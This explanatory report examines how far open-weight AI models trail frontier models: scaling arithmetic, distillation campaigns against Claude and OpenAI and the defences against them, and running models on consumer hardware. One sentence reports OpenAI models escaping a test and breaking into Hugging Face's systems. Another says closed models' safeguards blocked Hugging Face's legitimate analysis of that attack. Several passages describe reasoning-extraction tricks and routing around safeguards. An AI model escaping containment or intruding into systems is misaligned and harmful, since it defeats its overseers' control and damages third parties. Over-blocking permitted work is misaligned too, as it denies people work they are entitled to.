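They compare a follower who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much every year. Both also gain a factor of 3.9 a year from better chips and algorithms. By their equation, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as the follower, and to 0.01 after twenty.

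The timing of the peak depends on the scaling law: with an older version, in which returns diminish more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years. The evidence from real models is also mixed. On a broad knowledge test, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. When the researchers sorted models by number of parameters instead, the gap seemed constant or widening, though they called these data inconclusive.

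The lag can grow even as developers converge in this sense. At the same growth rates, the $1,000 developer would need 1.9 years to reach the level the leader reached after one year, and 9.7 years to reach the level the leader reached after five. Its lag would grow from 11 months to nearly five years while the difference in loss shrank. The longer lag would matter less if small differences in loss are not worth much.

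*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a reply published a year later, examines whether they are worth much. The team, which included all three of the original researchers, proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. Without an upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing. Most uncapped measures in common use rise faster than that.

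They illustrate this with METR's data on task length. The table applies their assumptions to a leader and a follower with a fixed budget, which start at the same level when GPT-4 is released. For both, hardware improves 1.36-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold each year. The leader also triples its investment each year.

| Years after GPT-4 | Longest task done half the time: leader | Longest task done half the time: follower | Success on a one-hour task: leader | Success on a one-hour task: follower |
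|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, the follower has nearly caught up for someone who only needs one-hour tasks done, but has fallen far behind for someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project. Both pairs of columns come from the same trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the assumed doubling time is at the slow end of the four to seven months that Tadepalli reports.

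In chess, a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so more computing power no longer helps anyone who only wants to beat humans. Someone who wants to beat other chess programs may still want as much of it as they can get.

The same distinction applies to dangerous capabilities. If harm becomes possible once a model can reliably guide a novice through a procedure, a developer with a fixed budget will eventually build such a model, however far ahead the leader moves. Breaking into a network whose defenders also use AI is more like chess between programs, because success depends on the attacker's ability relative to the defenders'. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect frontier-level ability to spread widely in some fields and stay concentrated in others.

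### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

Budgets probably matter most. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though these sums include serving customers. If a leader's training budget grows fourfold a year and a follower's only doubles, the lag grows by about four months a year, assuming a g of 3.9. The lag would start to shrink if leaders ran out of money to keep scaling and followers did not.

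The calculation changes if g differs between the leader and the follower. Secret methods slow the follower's progress without slowing the leader's. Methods that work best in large runs have much the same effect as a faster-growing budget for the leader. Fogelson and colleagues argue that either kind of method could delay convergence on capped measures by years, but that neither would prevent it as long as some progress still reaches everyone.

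Many estimates of the lag include only released models. If developers hold back their strongest models for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, these estimates could shrink while the leaders' real advantage grows. Withholding a model may also slow followers, since they can't study or copy it without access.

The measured lags provide a rough check on these formulas. Suppose an open-weight developer always spends a tenth as much as the leader and both budgets grow 3.6-fold a year. With a g of 3.9, the developer would trail by a little over ten months. That is close to the eight to ten months found on private tests in 2026, but well above the two to six months usual on public ones. With a g of 16, the median catch-up estimate, the lag would be about seven months. The true ratio of budgets is unknown, and a developer that spent a thirtieth as much as the leader would trail by 15 months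 with a g of 3.9. Cheaper chips and better pretraining alone therefore can't easily explain lags of a few months, unless open-weight developers spend nearly as much as their rivals. They probably also save a lot by learning from the leaders' models and published methods.

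## Distillation, publication and other routes to followers

A developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader can probably stay within a few months of it only by skipping some of the work the leader had to do. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, start from an existing open-weight model, or train on answers from the leader's model (distillation). In 2026 American companies published a lot of evidence that rivals were distilling their models on a huge scale. It is much less clear how many months distillation saves.

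### Papers, people and earlier models

Leaders publish less than they did in 2019, but followers can often catch up knowing only part of the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

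Followers also benefit from knowing that a method works. Before OpenAI released o1-preview, a company that used its compute to teach a model to reason at length risked getting nothing for it. Afterwards, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

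Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished methods with them, and some have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. But the leading developers can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. Silicon Valley researchers also swap technical secrets with friends at other companies after work, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert says that Chinese developers share more openly and that many build directly on each other's published models.

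Starting from an earlier open-weight model can save a follower the whole cost of pretraining. Researchers also experiment on open-weight models, and their findings go into later models. Meta's Llama was once the usual choice for this work, but by early 2026 Alibaba's Qwen had replaced it.

Most of these routes also help leaders, though, who read academic papers too and can inspect an open-weight model as closely as anyone. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied ideas help followers enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Copying also takes time, since a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to work out for themselves.

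Stolen or leaked weights would save a follower all of this effort. But apart from the LLaMA leak, there is little public evidence of thefts or leaks, so they probably don't explain the lags measured so far.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

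The developer first writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an API, and saves the replies. It then throws out the bad ones, either by running the code to see if it works or by asking a model to grade the answers. What is left becomes training data for supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's reply one token at a time. For a reply of n tokens, training tries to reduce

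loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token that the student thought had a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, and one it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.1. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself. The teacher can help here as well, by writing the tasks or marking the attempts.

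Distillation used to mean training a model on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. API users generally get only the text, which contains less information.

Early attempts to copy a model this way were disappointing. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it from ChatGPT. Their paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reports that the models impressed human raters but barely improved on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. The researchers concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

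Later results were much better, because the students started out stronger and the teachers' answers included long reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME, a competition mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. This was a real gain in ability on problems with checkable answers. The warning about weak base models still held, however, since the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data, nearly 30 times the most that the Berkeley team used.

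Reasoning helps because it shows the student how to reach an answer. If the answer to a problem is 204, a student trained only on "204" has a few digits to imitate and may memorise them. A reply with 5,000 tokens of reasoning shows which method the teacher tried first, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result. The student can apply the same methods to other problems.

For this reason, leading companies now hide their models' full reasoning and show users a summary. Anthropic measured the difference by training students on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). In a similar OpenAI experiment with cybersecurity tasks, students trained on the exact reasoning generally beat those trained on summaries,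 according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026).

### What the companies have reported

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers have to go through middlemen, who resell access from thousands of accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. The table gives the number of exchanges (each a request and its reply) reported in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

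| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
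| SenseTime | Not named | No figure; bought other users' transcripts |

Anthropic had first accused Alibaba in June, when it counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures can't be added together.

The numbers also cover different activities. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and used the transcripts to train several versions of Qwen. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training. If so, anyone who tested those companies' models through their APIs may sometimes have been testing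 Claude. This is another reason to put more trust in tests that researchers run on downloaded weights.

Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests to work out who was behind the accounts. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the accusations fairly convincing, but they come from Anthropic's private records, which outsiders can't check.

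OpenAI, Google and the American government have also reported distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google complained that one actor had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times, which is far below the numbers in Anthropic's reports. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on what the American AI companies told them.

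The accused have said little in reply. Alibaba had not answered questions from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), about the June accusation. The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation common across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He did not address the evidence about accounts, and Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. But he is right that the technique is common, and Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

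The companies making these accusations have a lot to gain from them. Free models of similar quality threaten their sales, and a person close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic's February post also argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy the company already supported. These interests are a reason to be careful with claims about how much Chinese developers depend on American models. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the distillation campaigns happened, because distillers are also paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away.

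### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

None of these reports estimates how far behind open-weight models would be without distillation. The best attempt to estimate the effect is in Epoch AI's April newsletter. Epoch considers developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power and guesses that distillation narrows that gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

The evidence for this guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat similar models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its makers used other methods besides distillation, so this result only puts an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, are probably several times smaller than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. These examples measure training data and model size, neither of which converts neatly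 into training compute.

By the rough estimate of the simple cost model used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is a little over ten months behind. If distillation lets that follower do the same work with a third of the computing, the lag falls to five and a half months. If the follower needs only a fifth, the lag is about three months.

Those results are similar to the lags found on public benchmarks, but the similarity doesn't confirm the explanation. A follower that spent 30% as much as the leader and never distilled anything would also be five and a half months behind.

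Lambert is more sceptical about distillation's future importance. In February he thought it probably accounted for much of the catch-up, but he expected it to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, for which a follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training. Interconnects adds that the number of exchanges is a crude measure, because a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict. Working out which answers help is a research problem.

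Distillation may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, if developers choose prompts that resemble well-known benchmarks. That would fit the longer lags on private tests, though training on benchmark-like tasks without a teacher model would have the same effect.

Much of the argument in July 2026 was about **Kimi K3**. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build it. Fable had been public for less than two months when K3 launched, so it is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability, though its answers could have helped in the last part of training. Anthropic later reported that nearly all the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models.

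The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's uneven results as support for the accusation. K3 came close to the best American models on general tests but scored less than half as high on ExploitBench. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of it and would be strong in everything except hacking.

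This is plausible, but it has problems. Anthropic's own research found that distilled models can gain dangerous skills in hacking and biology even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. Kimi K3.1 Pro was good at hacking even though Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data. K3 may have been weak at hacking simply because Moonshot had not yet given it much practice at long technical tasks.

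According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a better example of distillation aimed at hacking. Anthropic says Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into practice puzzles, collected solutions from another American developer's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Z.ai had first tried Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had also done a lot of further training of its own, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from distillation.

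Followers need access to a model to distil it. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Yet an open-weight model from Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's tests within about five months. Moonshot may have learned from other companies' public models, but the result suggests that restricting access to a model doesn't by itself keep its abilities out of followers' reach for long.

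Distillation probably saves followers several months. It is unlikely to be the main reason companies such as Moonshot can build strong models, since they also need good base models, a lot of computing power and their own reinforcement learning.

### The countermeasures of autumn 2026

By autumn, American developers had moved from banning accounts one at a time to protecting the reasoning itself. Newer Claude models return their reasoning encrypted, and Anthropic lets only the account that created it, or a linked one, use it again. New customers can't edit earlier parts of a conversation and then have the model continue from its old reasoning, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Separate programs look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for many of the blocked requests.

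Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that these steps cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes similar defences. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also banned up to tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks.

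Anthropic's percentage covers reasoning tokens taken by distillers (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026), and the company can only count the extraction it detects. Even a large cut may leave enough data to be useful. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude in its earlier campaign. A 90% cut would have left 10 billion, more than twice what it takes to distil R1, while a 99% cut would have left one billion. Today's followers probably need more data than the models distilled from R1 did, so the difference between 90% and 99% could matter a lot.

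Distillers can also switch models. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Z.ai's staff moved to models they thought were less protected, which is why Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defences. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that purchased transcripts are harder to stop than direct campaigns because the original requests come from ordinary users doing ordinary work. These transcripts now contain only summaries of the reasoning, but a student model can still learn something from those and the final answers.

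These measures also cause problems for legitimate users. Some developers had to rewrite their software, and Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand requests. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong.

By early December there was no clear sign that the countermeasures had lengthened the lag. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after many of the countermeasures were in place, and it was closer to the frontier on release than K3 had been. But Moonshot could have collected its data before the autumn. Models that begin training in 2027 will be a better test.

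### Why developers publish weights

The lag also depends on whether a company that has caught up then gives its model away. Companies that give away such expensive models do so mostly for commercial reasons.

Chinese companies can win foreign customers by releasing open models, because some, such as banks and hospitals, would not send their records to a server in China. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" if people were to use the company's models. Publishing a model also lets a company with few chips reach more users, since hosting firms supply the computers. Outside researchers improve the model and write up what they learn, at no cost to the developer.

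Customers also have reason to want downloadable models, because the safeguards on closed models can block legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran the downloadable model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, as Uren describes.

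Competition can push a company to open its models. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1, and named DeepSeek as a reason. Companies can also become less open. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. Meta once argued that open models were good for its business, but it reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

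Li's "right now" suggests that a company might stop giving away its best model once the company is well known abroad, because it would then need the publicity less and gain more from charging for access. Rising training costs would add to the pressure, because any hosting firm can sell a published model without having paid to train it. Most open models also attract very few users, so a mid-sized developer may get little publicity for its money.

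Governments could end the practice sooner. The Chinese government has promoted AI as a global public good, but by July it was reportedly considering limits on exporting open-weight models. Uren doubted that the government would stay comfortable with powerful hacking tools that anyone can download, and he suspected that the period of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending. After he wrote that, Moonshot still published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro.

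The lag could lengthen quickly if a handful of companies stopped releasing their models openly, even if followers kept learning as fast as before. By Raschka's figures, the lag in early December 2026 would have been up to twice as long if all Chinese developers had kept their recent models closed.

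## From downloadable weights to everyday devices and use

Even when developers publish their weights, most people cannot run the best open-weight models on anything they own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they need

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 44 cards. The actual download is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and would fill 49.

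The usual way to shrink a model is to store its weights at four bits, but Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, shows that the company has already done this. The only Dell machine the card lists as compatible is a server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips. For commercial use, Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips, according to the website Noqta. Even Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, at first offered K3 only through its cloud service, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

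### What fits on one graphics card

A graphics card needs room for more than the weights. Epoch AI uses a simple sum:

memory = weights + cache + overhead

Epoch AI assumes that running a model takes 0.54 bytes of memory per parameter for a typical four-bit file, about 7 gigabytes of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. The cache stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. On these assumptions, a 24-gigabyte graphics card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32-gigabyte card can hold one of about 40 billion.

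Longer texts leave less memory for the model. Some reasoning models generate 20,000 tokens on average, which would raise the cache to about 16 gigabytes. By the same calculation, the larger card could hold only about 25 billion parameters, although some methods shrink the cache.

### How a capability fits on a smaller machine

Kimi K3 will probably never run on an ordinary laptop. Usually, a much smaller model that can run on one comes out later, with similar scores.

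Developers make small models more capable partly by training them for longer. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times as much as an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many people to run a model can sensibly spend more on training a small one, because the developer pays the extra cost once and every user needs less memory.

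Better training data also helps, including answers from larger models. DeepSeek, for example, trained small Qwen models on R1's reasoning. Google's Gemma 3, released in March 2025, scores 10 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Gemma 4, released a year later with 31 billion parameters, scores 39. It still scores 32 with reasoning turned off, so longer reasoning does not account for most of the improvement.

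Rounding the weights to fewer bits saves memory without retraining. Going from 16 bits to four cuts a model to a quarter of its size and usually lowers its Intelligence Index score by one to three points, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). Some people go further and round different parts of a model by different amounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need about 150 gigabytes at four bits. A programmer known as antirez got it down to 80.8 gigabytes, an average of 2.3 bits per parameter, by rounding most of the weights severely and leaving the most sensitive parts at eight bits. At the same average, Kimi K3 would still need about 800 gigabytes.

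Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small component of the model selects which groups of parameters, or experts, to use. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion of its parameters are active for any one token.

Activating only some of a model's experts for each token mainly makes the model faster. It does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them must be in memory. A laptop's speed depends largely on how much data it must read from memory for each token. A conventional model with 70 billion parameters reads about 40 gigabytes per token, so a laptop that reads 546 gigabytes a second cannot produce more than about 14 tokens a second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is larger but activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token, and it runs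 at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run. The laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, while the best model's score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The paper attributes a sudden jump between March and October 2025 to mixture-of-experts models, but part of that jump had probably come earlier. Its March 2025 entry is Llama 3.3 70B, which scored lower than the previous entry. By then, DeepSeek had already released a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, in January, that scored far above the Qwen model it was based on, according to Epoch AI's data.

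### How long consumer hardware takes to catch up

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It included models of up to 28 billion parameters while Nvidia's 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 was the top card, and up to 40 billion once the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, replaced it. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time and measured how many months separated the two lines.

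Its data also show when a model that fit on the top card of the time first matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 (see the last two columns of the table).

| Measure | Average lag, months | First match for GPT-4o | Months after GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 7.4 | Phi-4, December 2024 | 7 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 7.3 | 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's answers, January 2025 | 8 |
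| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 | The same Qwen model | 8 |
| LM Arena, users' blind votes | 12.4 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 10 |

The lag was longest when measured by users' votes. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely than large ones to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than test scores suggest. Users' votes can also be misleading. Gemma 2 27B was rated above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a month before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which is 15 times the size of Gemma and is usually considered the first open model to match GPT-4. People may have been voting partly for a pleasant style.

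OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was harder to match. By August 2025, a model that runs on a single graphics card had equalled it on the Intelligence Index, but none had done so on the other three measures.

Newer measurements range from about five months to a year.

Epoch AI's capabilities index gives one of the longer lags. *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of 144 for a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model from February 2026. The frontier had reached that level 11 months earlier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's data on the best closed models. But the uncertainty range for Gemini's score is nearly five points wide, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. The LM Arena rating reported for Gemma 4 31B in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives a lag of about 12 months, also counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, although ratings from different dates are not strictly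 comparable.

The Intelligence Index suggests a shorter wait. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5, then eight months old, but only at GPT-5's medium reasoning setting. In August, Qwen3.8 27B, a newer model of the same size, scored 52, one point behind the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). GLM-5.2 had been about level with GPT-5.4, released in early March, so a model small enough to run on one card had come within roughly five months of the frontier.

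This happened much sooner than at least one enthusiast expected. In a talk published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a 32-gigabyte card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called that estimate conservative.

However, the August score probably overstates the small model's ability. Artificial Analysis tests models on servers, at full precision and with plenty of memory for long texts, so a four-bit copy on a gaming card would do slightly worse. The firm has since replaced many of its tests with harder, mostly agentic ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model scores only 20 on the new version. Harder tests lower every model's score, so this result does not show that Qwen has fallen further behind larger models, though it leaves them plenty of room to do better.

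### From first access to a personal computer

Epoch AI measured the lag of 6 to 12 months for consumer hardware from the original frontier model, so that figure already includes the lag of about four months for models that need a server. Subtracting the server lag gives the time the last step takes, from server to consumer hardware.

| Evidence | Frontier to any open-weight model, months | Frontier to one consumer card, months | Last step, months |
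|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 3.5 | 6 to 12 | 3 to 9 |
| Epoch AI's index, early 2026 | 4 to 6 | 11 | 5 to 7 |
| Intelligence Index, summer 2026 | 3.4 | About 5 | About 2 |
| solresol's estimate, July 2026 | 4 to 8 | 14 to 28 | 10 to 20 |

The last row comes from solresol, a commentator who admits to being "demonstrably terrible at forecasting". These estimates are rough judgements, and they differ partly because they use different definitions of catching up. solresol expects a gaming PC to match a frontier model's features first and its dependability rather later.

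On general public tests, capabilities have recently taken between five months and a year to get from the first closed model to a good gaming PC, and closer to a year by most measures. The time is probably longer on private tests, whose questions are kept secret. *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models running on servers were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private tests. If getting from servers to a gaming PC takes another two to nine months, the total is between 10 and 19 months. Nobody seems to have measured that last step on private tests, so it could well take longer.

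Factual knowledge is likely to take longest to reach small machines. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10 at the setting where the two models were otherwise level. Artificial Analysis attributes this gap to size, since a model with fewer parameters can store less and longer reasoning does not make up for it. A web search can supply the missing facts, but then the user is no longer working entirely offline.

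The ability to do long autonomous tasks may also take longer to reach everyday devices, though the evidence is mixed. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5's medium setting by 55 to 46 on the Artificial Analysis tests of agentic work. In a talk on AI Engineer's site, the speaker said that no local model could work properly inside Claude Code a year earlier, but that a single gaming card could now run a much more capable one.

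Time and memory are the practical difficulties. On the new Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B took about 29 minutes per task even on hosting firms' servers, and it read about 77 tokens for every one it wrote. On a laptop, a text of more than about 10,000 tokens slows a model by 30 to 50 percent, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, and the cache takes up more and more of the memory. A small model can therefore be capable of a long job but too slow to be worth using.

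These limits matter for hacking, where the government tests involve long attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched Claude Mythos Preview in November 2026, but it needs a server. If the move from server to gaming PC takes two to nine months, as it has on general tests, a model with similar skills could run on a gaming PC between January and August 2027. solresol expects this in 2028 or 2029. The 2027 dates assume that smaller models can learn to carry out long attacks as easily as they learn to answer exam questions, which is doubtful.

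A $2,500 graphics card is still not an everyday device. solresol estimates that ordinary office computers are 26 to 40 months behind the frontier, partly because companies replace them slowly. The investor Tunguz reports that a version of Gemma 4 small enough for a phone matched GPT-4o after 23 months, but the comparison used a single test of short programming problems.

People may not need a frontier model for most of what they ask. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared answers from models that run on local hardware with those from frontier models. The local models did at least as well on 23.2% of questions in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. These were single-reply chat and reasoning questions, which resemble everyday chatbot use much more than a day's programming.

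### Renting an open model from a host

People can use a large open-weight model without waiting for a smaller version, because hosting firms sell access to it by the token. Customers need no special hardware, and several competing firms usually offer the same model.

Open models can be very cheap this way. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found them 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of equal ability. In July 2026, Tunguz found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. His comparison does not adjust for ability, and by then the leading open models had become very large and expensive to run.

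Competition between hosts does not always lower prices quickly. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven firms offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many models through one account. Most charged the same price as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

K3's licence may be one reason. A hosting business must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot therefore keeps some legal control over large hosts, though it has no technical control over the copies on their servers.

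Renting is often cheaper than buying hardware, even for a model that can run at home. About ten hosts sell Qwen3.8 27B, typically for $3 per million output tokens. At that price, the $2,500 cost of a graphics card would cover over 800 million tokens. Tunguz's own machine generated 52 tokens a second, so it would take about six months of continuous use to produce that many. This comparison leaves out electricity and the charge for input tokens, but it suggests that light users have little financial reason to buy hardware.

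Hosted models are also faster. Tunguz gave 25 tasks from his work, such as summarising articles, to Qwen3.8 27B on his own machine and to DeepSeek V4 Flash on a server. A third model graded the answers blind and gave both models an average of 8.0 out of 9. The local model took 7.2 seconds per task, and the hosted one took 1.1. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles describes paying for the same DeepSeek model, at $0.14 per million input tokens, because the models that had fitted on his own hardware were not good enough for much productive work. He suspected the price was heavily subsidised.

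The main reasons to run a model at home are privacy and independence from hosting companies. These companies also differ in how well they run a model, and in August 2026 Artificial Analysis launched an index that compares their accuracy.

### Who actually uses open models

All the usual ways of measuring how much people use open models have large blind spots.

Download counts are the easiest measure of use to find. Meta announced in 2024 that its Llama models had nearly 350 million downloads, a figure that Björkegren cites as a sign of demand. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because a company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, while a hosting firm needs only one copy for all its customers.

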